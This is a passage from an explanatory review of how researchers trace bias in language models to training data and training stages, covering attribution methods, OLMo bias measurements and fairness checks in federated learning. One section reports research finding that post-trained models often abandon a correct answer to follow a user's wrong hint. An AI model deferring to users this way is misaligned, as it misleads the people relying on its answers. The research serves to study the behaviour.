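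The classifiers were good at finding unsafe text, but their results don't show whether the model learned anything from it. To check that attribution could show this, Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the models, which became safer. Gradient methods also outperformed word matching on a task about facts. The researchers replaced names in the training documents, such as Microsoft with Google, so that shared words would not reveal which documents were relevant. With Llama 3.2 1B, gradient similarity found 58 percent of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 24 percent for word matching and 55 percent for representation similarity.

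None of this is close to tracing the age gap in GPT-4o mini's resumes. The unsafe examples came from collections of toxic chats and harmful requests, so despite its name the task did not measure how models treat different groups. The researchers also knew that the data contained a small, distinctive set of examples to find.

### Do high scores identify causes?

If a document contributes to a behaviour, deleting it should weaken that behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. To find out why the models sometimes decline to answer unanswerable questions, they used influence functions to rank the examples in a fine-tuning dataset. They then took the 2.5 percent of examples at either end of the ranking and deleted them or doubled their weight.

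Neither change reliably did better than leaving the data alone, and some results were the opposite of those predicted. Trying different weights didn't help.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with refusals, the models declined more often, and the increase was larger than when the researchers rewrote randomly chosen examples. Replacing the answers with direct ones made the models decline less often. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite to change the models' behaviour efficiently. But the new answers taught the models something the old ones had not, so this result doesn't show that the original examples had caused the behaviour.

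A company could still use influence scores to choose which sample conversations to rewrite, even if it doesn't learn where its chatbot's portrayal of women engineers came from.

Attribution methods also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. It sorted the methods into four families by whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or overlapping words. Rankings from different families had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible.

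Methods from the same family agreed more closely, particularly on which of two documents mattered more. One method's scores could consistently predict another's choice more than 75 percent of the time only when both methods came from the same family; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The word-matching methods tended to respond to repeated instructions and templates, while the gradient and embedding methods more often grouped examples that called for a similar kind of answer.

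Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the rankings with the results of retraining, so their study can't show which family is right. They point out that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports a preferred conclusion. A developer accused of using sexist training data could choose a method that ranks the disputed documents low. Auditors could guard against this by choosing the method before they see any results and confirming its main findings by retraining.

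### Tracing internal concepts to documents

Two methods from 2026 try to link what researchers find inside a model to particular training documents.

The first is Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, who start from a direction in the model's internal states, like the directions for gender and race that Karvonen and Marks used. In an ordinary influence function, f usually measures how well the model predicts one particular answer. Concept Influence replaces it with

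f = v · a

where a is the model's internal state and v is the direction for the concept. The scores then estimate how much each training example strengthened the concept, whatever words the answer happens to contain.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on character traits. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets, including medical advice and computer code, in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in general, which they measured by scoring how "evil" its answers were. Deleting the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest lowered the score more than deleting those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. On the insecure code dataset, training on the full mixture produced a score near 1 out of 100, while training on only the most influential examples produced a score about ten times higher.

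One case shows why the direction helps. The fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence linked it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, almost all of them from the harmful half of the data.

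The method took about as long as ordinary influence functions, roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A much simpler test, which measures how far each example's internal state points along v, took under a minute. The simpler test did well when the training data resembled the questions used to test the model, but it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of maths problems containing mistakes.

An auditor could in principle use Concept Influence with a direction for gender to look for training documents that link "engineer" with men. But Kowal and colleagues studied only the "evil" trait and flattery, and most of their datasets contained a large block of examples designed to be bad, which ordinary web text does not.

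In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) trace a component of the network instead of a direction. They choose f to measure how well the component does its job, and calculate the gradients and the Hessian only for that component's weights. They use this method to study induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern. For example, if "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Ms".

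They retrained small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, during the period when these heads normally form. Removing up to 10 percent of the training samples, chosen by their influence scores, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating the same samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had almost no effect, so the samples chosen by score did affect how the heads formed.

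The induction heads eventually reached a similar strength in every case. Some induction ability developed even when the researchers blocked learning from 95 percent of the samples. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that particular samples control how fast the heads form, but that whether they finally form is a "collective property" of the training data. A common stereotype might form in the same way, in which case deleting the highest-scoring documents would only delay it.

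Many of the most influential samples were repetitive computer markup, mathematical typesetting or strings of meaningless characters, which a person would not have searched for. If components that carry gender associations also depend on unexpected material, an auditor who searched the corpus for sexist text could miss some of what shaped them. Chen and colleagues did not examine bias, so nobody yet knows whether those components depend on such material.

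### Matching text is not finding a cause

OLMoTrace is a tool that links a model's answers to its full training data within seconds. The Allen Institute for AI offers it for its fully open OLMo models, the largest of which learned from about 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it works:

1. The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
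2. It keeps the stretches made of the least common words, since a long or unusual phrase is more informative than "on the other hand".
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

The search is fast because the tool uses a pre-sorted index of the training data. Tracing an average answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds. The tool also searches the post-training data, where in one example it found a step from a maths solution. Such a match would be a useful clue for someone trying to work out where a model's habit came from.

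However, Liu and colleagues warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer. A document can also strongly influence an answer even if the two share no long phrase.

Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code and then searched for the original. OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source first far less often than another method did. Each new name broke the matching text into short fragments that many other documents also contained.

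This kind of search is even less suited to group bias. If an OLMo model wrote resumes that portrayed women as younger than men, OLMoTrace might find the source of a stock phrase about teamwork. But the bias would appear only when graduation dates were compared across hundreds of resumes, and no single phrase would contain it.

### Attribution with limited access

All the gradient methods need the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI keep secret. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could instead train a different model on the same data, calculate scores with it, and apply them to the original model.

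To test how well this works, they retrained each original model on 50 random subsets of its data. They then added up the scores of the documents in each subset and checked whether the totals ranked the retrained models' outputs correctly. The result is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for an unrelated one.

| Original model | Substitute | Size compared with the original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
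| ResNet-9 (images) | The same design | 100% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | A tiny network of similar design | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | A simple network of another type | 4% | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 (text) | The same design | 100% | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | A tiny GPT-2 | 3% | 0.10 |

A substitute worked best when it came from the same architecture family, meaning that its parts fit together in a similar way, and its size mattered less. When the outsider had to guess the architecture and chose a very different one, the scores were close to useless. The ResNet-18 result also shows that models with similar names can have different designs.

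Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the substitutes by training them to imitate the original model's outputs. This made their answers more like the original's but hardly changed the quality of the scores. Querying a chatbot would therefore do little to help an outsider who doesn't know how it is built.

Even the best scores in the table are low. With an identical GPT-2 design, the correlation was only 0.17. A GPT-2 model that had not been fine-tuned on the data scored 0.18, slightly better than the 0.16 of one that had. An auditor could therefore skip the fine-tuning, but the result also suggests that the scores partly reflect general similarities between texts rather than what a particular model learned from them.

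In all these experiments, the outsider had the complete training set. Zhang and colleagues excluded cases with missing data because they define the task as scoring each training document, which requires having all of them. An auditor could train a substitute for GPT-4o mini on a public corpus such as Dolma and score every document in that corpus, but the scores would apply to the substitute rather than to GPT-4o mini. Only someone with OpenAI's training data could look for the documents behind the resume gap. In federated learning, even the developer lacks the data needed for such a search.

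## At which stage of training does bias enter?

Attribution methods can't yet identify which documents a model learned a stereotype from, but it is easier to find the stage of training at which the model learned it. A researcher only has to measure the same bias at several points in training and see when it changes. This requires a fully open model, such as one from the OLMo family. The results so far suggest that stereotypes about groups mostly form early in pre-training. Post-training changes how they show up in a model's answers and brings out some other biases that pre-trained models hardly show.

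### From the corpus to the finished model

Thaler and colleagues measured how strongly 220 occupations were linked with men or women at four points: in the Dolma corpus, in the OLMo 7B base model trained on it, after fine-tuning on sample conversations, and after further training on preferred and rejected answers. For each occupation, they took up to 100,000 Dolma documents and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. They then had the three models write over three million texts about people in the same jobs, using 23 prompts per model and four settings for word selection.

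Their stereotype score measures how far each occupation is from an even split between men and women. With only two genders, the formula reduces to

stereotype score = |share of women − 0.5|

averaged over all the occupations. A score of 0 means an even split everywhere, and 0.5 means that every occupation belongs entirely to one gender. The researchers also calculated how much the share of women changed, on average, between the corpus and each model's texts.

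| Point in training | Stereotype score | Women's share compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After fine-tuning on conversations | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| Final model | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The final model writes about women far more often than the corpus does, but the two have the same score because the score ignores direction. An occupation with 20 percent women gets the same 0.30 as one with 80 percent. An auditor who compared only the scores might wrongly conclude that the model copies its data.

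For example, architects, drafters and engineers, whom Thaler and colleagues group together, had a score of 0.31 in Dolma, which means that about 19 percent of the gendered words were female. In the final model, women's share was about 70 percent, a rise of 51 points. The score fell to 0.20 because the share was closer to an even split, although the imbalance had reversed and was still large. In construction jobs, women's share rose by only 10 points, and the final model still wrote mostly about men.

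OLMo 7B is a real example of the pattern in the invented pipeline D. Pre-training lowered the share of women by 8.5 points and post-training raised it by 35.6, for a net increase of 27.1 points. The effects of the two stages cancelled out in the stereotype score, but not in the share of women.

The 8.5-point loss in pre-training is a measured case of bias amplification. Always picking the most likely word can't fully explain it, because one of the four settings drew words at random according to the model's probabilities, and the choice of setting and prompt made little difference to the results.

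Part of the loss may come from how the researchers counted. They counted words within sentences in the corpus, but classified each of the models' texts as a whole and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Suppose each text mentions two people, each with an independent 25 percent chance of being a woman. Then 6.25 percent of the texts would be entirely about women and 56.25 percent entirely about men. Discarding the mixed texts would reduce women's share to 10 percent, even though the model had not amplified any bias. Most texts about a worker probably mention one main person, so the real distortion should be smaller.

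The gain in post-training has a similar problem. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so Thaler and colleagues gave it openings to complete, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", but asked the two post-trained models to describe a specific person with the job. Some of the jump from the base model to the first fine-tuned one may come from this change in prompts. The two post-trained models answered the same prompts, so the further gain of 16.6 points between them is better evidence that training changed the share.

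The preference data may explain that last gain. It consists of pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the rejected one. Male words outnumbered female words in both sets, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8 percent) than in the rejected ones (20.4 percent). Training on this difference would push a model towards writing about women. An auditor who counted words only in the preferred answers would see a male majority and expect the opposite. Nobody retrained the model on altered pairs, so this explanation is untested.

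### A newer model and a different starting point

A later model from the same family, with two more years of development behind it, gave a similar result in post-training but a different one in the base model. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B at four checkpoints: the base model, after fine-tuning on conversations, after training on preferences, and after a last stage that rewards answers software can check. They had each checkpoint write short stories about workers in 15 occupations. For half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt gave the worker's gender. For the other half, the model had to supply it, and a second model classified the worker in each story as male, female or neither.

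Every stage of post-training raised the odds that the model made the worker a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times in the final model. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so how much the same multiple changes women's share of a job depends on the share they started with. If the base model made half of doctors and 2 percent of carpenters women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise those shares to 76 percent and 6 percent.

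This is why a model can write about women much more often and still keep its stereotypes. In the real results, the odds that a carpenter was female were less than a hundredth of the odds for an artist, while the odds for a secretary were about eight times those for an artist. Gadhia and colleagues found that the model gave women more than their real share of the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and that the excess grew during post-training. Whether that is an improvement depends on the reference used, because writing about women more often moves engineers closer to an even split but nurses further from it.

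The fine-tuning data doesn't explain the shift. Across about 2.1 million examples, female words were 7.7 percent more common than male ones, which seems far too little to double the odds. Most mentions of the 15 occupations were linked with men, so a developer who checked this dataset for occupational stereotypes before using it would have predicted more men in the stories. A small number of examples that resemble the task, such as requests for a character sketch, might matter more than the average over a dataset full of code and mathematics, but the researchers didn't test this.

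As in the older study, the base model received a different kind of prompt from the later checkpoints, so the jump to 2.31 mixes the effects of training and wording. The later checkpoints shared a prompt, but the uncertainty ranges for their odds overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11 after fine-tuning and 2.14 to 4.62 in the final model). The steady rise from stage to stage is therefore less certain than the overall increase.

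The two base models also differed in how they represented women. OLMo 7B wrote about women less often than its corpus did, whereas the OLMo 3 base model already exceeded women's share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered for the study. The models' training data and prompts were different, and either could explain the discrepancy. It would be unsafe to assume that pre-training always lowers women's share and post-training always raises it.

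A different bias appeared when the prompt stated the worker's gender. Post-training made the content of stories about men much more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after fine-tuning (0.27), and the final model's were not clearly more varied than the base model's. An auditor who counted how often each gender appeared would have missed this bias, because the prompt had already set the gender.

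### How early stereotypes appear

These studies looked at only one checkpoint from pre-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered the rest, testing more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. It relied mainly on two benchmarks made of paired sentences. In one pair, one sentence says that people say Italy is full of lazy people, and the other says that people say it is full of diligent people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability. A score of 50 is meant to indicate no preference.

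The table follows OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the CrowS-Pairs benchmark. Mid-training comes between pre-training and post-training and uses a smaller dataset.

| Checkpoint | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 20.7 |
| 0.5% of pre-training | 54.9 | 59.7 | 55.5 | 34.2 |
| 6.8% of pre-training | 58.1 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 43.2 |
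| End of pre-training | 59.7 | 64.7 | 59.5 | 43.2 |
| End of mid-training | 59.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| After fine-tuning on conversations | 59.1 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 41.4 |
| Finished model | 59.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 44.1 |

More than half of the rise in the overall bias score during pre-training came in the first 0.5 percent of pre-training, and almost nine-tenths came in the first 6.82 percent. After that, the overall score hardly changed. Some categories shifted a little in post-training, with the gender score rising and the race score falling.

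The first row shows a weakness in the benchmark. A model with random weights has learned nothing about religion, yet it gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in only 20.7 percent of the religion pairs. An untrained model assigns all tokens about the same probability, so its score mostly reflects how the two sentences split into tokens. Some of the early rise must therefore come from this tokenization effect fading as the model learns English, rather than from the model learning stereotypes. For the same reason, the final score of 44.1 for religion doesn't prove that the model disfavors religious stereotypes.

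Comparing the model with its training data gives better evidence. In a sample of the model's training corpus, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information to measure how much more strongly each group was associated with the stereotyped word than with the alternative. They then checked whether the pairs with the most lopsided associations were also the ones where the model favoured the stereotype. They adjusted for sentence length and word frequency, which should remove much of the accidental effect in the first row.

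There was no positive correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, about 0.1% of the way through OLMo 2 1B's pre-training, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks, and this held for Pythia 1B too. It rose sharply early on and then stayed fairly stable, including through post-training. Most types of bias showed the correlation separately, so it was not due to one unusual category.

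The models were also learning to predict ordinary text over the same period. OLMo 2 1B's score on a test of guessing the last word of a passage rose with its bias score, with a correlation of 0.96 over the first ten checkpoints. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes by the same process as it learns language, because both consist partly of knowing which words tend to appear together. If so, a developer can't expect to stop pre-training at a point where the model writes well but hasn't yet learned the stereotypes.

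The correlation doesn't prove that the word pairs caused the bias. A corpus in which two words often appear together probably also contains subtler statements of the same stereotype, and the model could have learned from those. But the timing and the link to the model's own corpus make pre-training data a much more likely source than any later stage of training.

### Associations that post-training leaves in place

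To test whether post-training changes a stereotype inside the model, Yahia and colleagues extended causal tracing, which blurs a word and restores internal states one at a time. They put a state from the pre-trained model into its post-trained version, then did the reverse. If post-training had changed how the model represents a group, a state from the other version should restore less of the stereotyped preference than one from the same version.

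Swapping the source of the state barely changed how much it restored. At the word for the group in the first layer, the difference was at most 0.024 on a scale where 1 means full recovery. This held for gender, race and profession in small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The strength of the preferences changed somewhat more. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14 percent in OLMo 2 and seemed to shrink by 9 percent in Llama 3.2, although that drop could be chance.

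Agreement is easy to find in the first layer because the internal state there still mostly reflects the word itself. Post-training also barely changed these models' weights. The median similarity between matching sets of weights before and after was 0.995 for OLMo 2 and above 0.999 for Qwen2.5, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. But the later layers gave similar results, so the experiment is still good evidence that post-training built on the existing associations instead of replacing them.

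This result differs from the large shifts in the two studies of occupations mostly because the researchers measured different things. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to two finished sentences, whereas Thaler and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues read what the models wrote on request. Post-training can teach a model to write about women more often without removing its association between carpentry and men, and both occupation studies found that the most male-dominated jobs stayed the most male.

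An auditor therefore needs to test both the model's probabilities and its written answers. OLMo's post-training would seem to have done almost nothing if the auditor tested only probabilities, and might seem to have removed a bias against women if the auditor tested only written answers.

Yahia and colleagues tried a third benchmark, which asks multiple-choice questions, but the early checkpoints often couldn't give a valid answer. Even after post-training, the models with 1 and 7 billion weights strongly favoured particular answer letters, which can push a bias score towards zero whatever the model has learned.

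### Changing the data or the random seed

If stereotypes come from pre-training data, changing the data should change them. Yahia and colleagues tested this on 25 models from the published DataDecide collection. All have the same design and learned from 100 billion tokens, but each used a different data recipe, with some sources removed, filtered or mixed.

The effect of removing training data on bias scores followed no simple rule. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two. Removing a collection of instruction examples lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the overall score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

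Random chance could explain many of these differences. Each training run begins with a random seed, a number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of its data. In a separate comparison of ten small Pythia models that differed only in their seed, the overall score ranged from 48.8 to 52.8. A change of one or two points after removing a source is well within that four-point spread, and the comparison of recipes used only one seed per recipe.

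Scores for individual categories varied far more. The physical appearance score ranged from 45.8 to 65.3 across the ten seeds, a difference of 19.44 points. This category has only 72 pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs. The gender category has 320 pairs, and its score varied by 4.4 points. A company could train the same model twice on the same data and get one version that appeared neutral about people's looks and another that appeared clearly biased. An auditor who saw only the second version might waste a lot of time searching the corpus for the reason.

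One data change did have an effect too large to dismiss easily. When developers kept only the 3 percent of a web corpus that a classifier for educational text rated highest, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2 to 52.0, though the score on the other benchmark fell only from 61.9 to 60.0. This result gives some support to Yahia and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing needs to happen during pre-training. But the filter was drastic, and the earlier case of C4's blocklist shows that such filters can remove some groups' writing along with the stereotypes about them.

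### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A more direct way to separate the effects of two training stages is to swap one of them between models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. A model shows the framing effect, for example, if it prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to the same treatment described as having a 10 percent death rate. Only a few of the 32, such as stereotyping, concern groups of people.

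Researchers took two pre-trained models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, and the two datasets that developers had used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned each model on its own dataset and on the other's, using three random seeds for each pairing, which produced twelve models. If the fine-tuning data caused the biases, models that shared a dataset should have similar patterns of bias. The similarities should instead be between models built from the same pre-trained model if pre-training was the cause.

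The models' biases mostly followed the pre-trained model. On a measure of how well the models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping them by pre-trained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Even the highest score is weak, so pre-training had the larger influence but did not fully determine the pattern. Itzhak and colleagues found the same tendency in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

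Pre-training here means everything that differed between the original models. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and corpus, so the experiment can't show that the influence comes from the data. The researchers also fine-tuned with a method that trains only a small set of added weights, which may limit how much fine-tuning can change a model. This objection is less serious because the Llama and Mistral versions used full fine-tuning.

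On a test of whether a model accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds true, OLMo scored 0.00 before fine-tuning and 0.53 after it. On a related test with valid arguments, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. An auditor who checked only the base models would have found almost no bias and blamed the fine-tuning data. Yet for two biases on which OLMo and T5 moved in opposite directions after their original fine-tuning, most of the models kept their direction after the fine-tuning data was swapped. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias that forms in pre-training and that fine-tuning makes visible.

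The stage at which a test first detects a bias may therefore not be the stage that determined it. Comparing checkpoints, as the studies of OLMo did, can only show at which stage the bias is first detected. To find out what determined it, researchers need to run an experiment that changes one stage and holds the others fixed.

### Biases that pre-trained models rarely show

Giving in to a user's suggestion is a different kind of bias, since it needn't involve a group of people. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily irrelevant cues could change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The cues included a remark such as "I think the answer is (C)", worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without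 the cue and chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

Researchers compared pre-trained and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Llama 3.1 flipped 11 times before post-training and about 5,950 times after. In four of the five families, the pre-trained version flipped less than 4 percent as often as the post-trained version. In OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints, the flip rate on questions the model could answer rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after fine-tuning on conversations, the first stage of post-training.

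A base model might still carry the bias internally without acting on it. Gupta and colleagues tested this by trying to predict from the base model's internal states which questions the finished model would flip on. Because some questions are harder than others, they subtracted how well the same prediction worked without the cue. In the four families, this left a signal of only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 would be perfect. The corresponding signal in the finished models was 0.20 to 0.31, which the researchers estimated to be three to five times as strong. The multiple is rough because they corrected for hard questions only in the base models. Only the user's explicit suggestion left a clear trace in the base models.

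The fifth family, Qwen2.5, was an exception, because its base model flipped even more often than its finished version. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may be because Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pre-training data and write some of it, but they couldn't test the idea. If they are right, one model's post-training can affect the next model's pre-training, so the causes of bias can't be cleanly divided between the two stages.

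### How both findings can be true

A model can pick up the stereotype that carpenters are men during pre-training, because writers mention men near carpentry more often and the model has to reflect that to predict their next word well. Deference to users can enter later, during fine-tuning on conversations. Pre-training data includes many conversations, but fine-tuning is what trains the model to be the helpful party in one. A model that learns to take a user's words seriously may also learn to take a wrong hint seriously.

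The two groups also asked different questions. Gupta and colleagues compared the same model before and after post-training, which shows when a behaviour appears. Itzhak and colleagues swapped fine-tuning data between models, which shows what the pattern depends on. Their base models also had little visible bias on several tests, so the results may not conflict even for the same bias. Nobody appears to have swapped fine-tuning data between Llama and OLMo and measured sycophancy. That experiment might show that the amount of sycophancy depends on the fine-tuning, while the cues that work best depend on the base model.

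The evidence suggests that pre-training supplies most of the associations behind bias between groups, and that post-training affects which of them appear in the model's responses and how strongly. A company can probably get its chatbot to write about more women engineers through post-training. Making the chatbot stop linking engineering with men would be harder, and may require changes to the pre-training data that researchers can't yet specify reliably.

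### Do small open models tell us about large closed ones?

All the models in these studies are small by current standards. Yahia and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, and their experiments with seeds, recipes and internal states used models with 1.5 billion or fewer. Leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but the best open-weight models now have around a trillion weights.

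There are some reasons to expect the main pattern to carry over to other models. Stereotypes appeared early in every OLMo 2 and Pythia model that Yahia and colleagues followed, with sizes from 410 million to 13 billion weights. Learning which words go together helps any model predict human text. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured women over men, as the finished OLMo models do. A shift in post-training like the one in OLMo could explain this.

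The findings about post-training are the least likely to carry over to large companies' models. These companies now put far more work into post-training than the makers of these small models did, and they train specifically against biases that would embarrass them. More extensive training might change the internal associations that survived post-training in OLMo 2. Large developers also report using synthetic data, often generated by other models, so the problem that may have affected Qwen2.5 could be common.

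The resume gap in GPT-4o mini probably began in pre-training, because Guilbeault and colleagues found the link between women and youth in GPT-2 Large, which had no post-training. That finding reveals little about how large the gap in GPT-4o mini was before post-training, or whether post-training widened it. OpenAI could find out without tracing any training documents. Its staff could give the pre-trained checkpoint the opening lines of a resume under each of the 32 names and let it fill in the graduation year. They could then compare those years with the finished model's, using the same opening lines for both so that a difference in prompts doesn't affect the result.

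## What if the developers cannot see the data either?

OpenAI's staff could make that comparison because they have GPT-4o mini's checkpoints and training data. Other developers know much less about what their models learned from. Hospitals that train a model together don't share their records with each other, and a company that builds on a downloaded model rarely gets that model's training data. A developer who trains a model on text from another model can read all of it and still miss a bias that the text passes on.

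### How a federated model learns

In federated learning, a central server coordinates the hospitals' training. Hatherley and colleagues describe each round in three stages:

1. The server chooses which hospitals will take part.
2. It sends them the current model. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends back the changes to the weights.
3. The server combines the changes into a new shared model and sends it out, and the process begins again.

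The standard way to combine them, federated averaging, gives more weight to hospitals with more data:

new weight = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the value hospital k ended up with, nₖ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records. If a hospital with 9,000 records returns 0.2 and one with 1,000 returns 0.6, the new value is 0.24. A small hospital with unusual patients may therefore have little effect on the model it gets back.

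A federated model can be as accurate as an ordinary one. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, predicted deaths in hospital using records from 85,917 patients at 49 American hospitals. Federated training matched training on the pooled records, although death rates ranged from 5.3 to 17.5 percent between hospitals. The researchers could make this comparison only because they had all the records from a research database, which the developer of a real federated model wouldn't have.

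Equal accuracy overall doesn't guarantee equal treatment of groups. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, found that a few participants' bias against under-represented groups could spread to all participants through the shared model. The bias was also greater than in a model trained on the same data in one place, so the federated procedure must have added some of it. Even an auditor who saw every participant's data would not find the source of that added bias.

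### What the developer cannot check

Hatherley and colleagues argue that developers of a federated model can't tell whether the combined data are heavily skewed towards some groups, and have very little opportunity to correct poor labels. The developers also can't trace errors to their source. For example, the model might learn a false association from one hospital's bad data, leading doctors elsewhere to give patients the wrong treatment. If nobody can identify the hospital, nobody can hold it responsible, and the developers may have to redesign the model and withdraw it from every site.

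They see a deeper conflict between federated learning and training data attribution, and say the two can't be combined. Federated learning is meant to stop people from drawing conclusions about the data, while attribution depends on drawing them.

That is true of a developer who wants to see which patients' records influenced an output. But each hospital has its own records and receives the shared model every round, so it could in principle calculate gradient scores like those in TracIn and report only the total. The total would estimate how far that hospital's data had pushed the model towards a biased output. The developer would have to trust the hospital's calculation, and the scores would be no more reliable than they are for ordinary models.

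Demographic balance should be easier still, because hospitals can count their patients. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that learning a general property of a dataset poses little risk to privacy, since it reveals nothing specific to one person. The exception is a dataset about only one or a few people, such as the health readings on somebody's phone. A large hospital could safely report what share of its patients are Black women over 65, but a clinic with two such patients might not be able to. Some of the opacity in federated learning therefore comes from what hospitals have agreed to report, which they could change without sharing any records.

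### Measuring bias without pooling records

Each hospital can also test the shared model on its own patients and compare the results by group. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* did this at two University of Florida centres. Accuracy differed significantly between women and men for sepsis, cardiovascular complications and blood clots at both centres. It differed significantly by race only for in-hospital deaths at both centres and sepsis at one. A model trained on the pooled data showed similar patterns, which suggests that federated training was not the main cause.

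Hospitals have to combine such results carefully. One common measure, the equal opportunity difference, compares how often a model correctly identifies the people in each group who should get a positive result. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference across a federation is not the average of the local ones. The two can be far apart.

| | Black patients who need treatment | Correctly identified | White patients who need treatment | Correctly identified | Gap |
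|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 45 (50%) | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 81 (90%) | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 54 (54%) | 100 | 86 (86%) | 32 points |

Neither hospital has a gap, but the federation has a large one, because the model works badly at the hospital that treats most of the Black patients. If the hospitals reported only their gaps, the developer would conclude that the model was fair.

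The hospitals should therefore report counts. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) describes a method in which each hospital adds random noise to its counts and encrypts them, and the server calculates only the overall gap. This protects patients well but hides which hospital is responsible for the gap. The noise matters most for small groups, since an error of five people barely changes a count of 5,000 but changes a count of 20 by a quarter.

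Federated statistics can be very accurate when little noise is added. *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* reports that federated results closely matched those from pooled data, including for subgroups. The study used logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network, but hospitals can count errors by group the same way for both.

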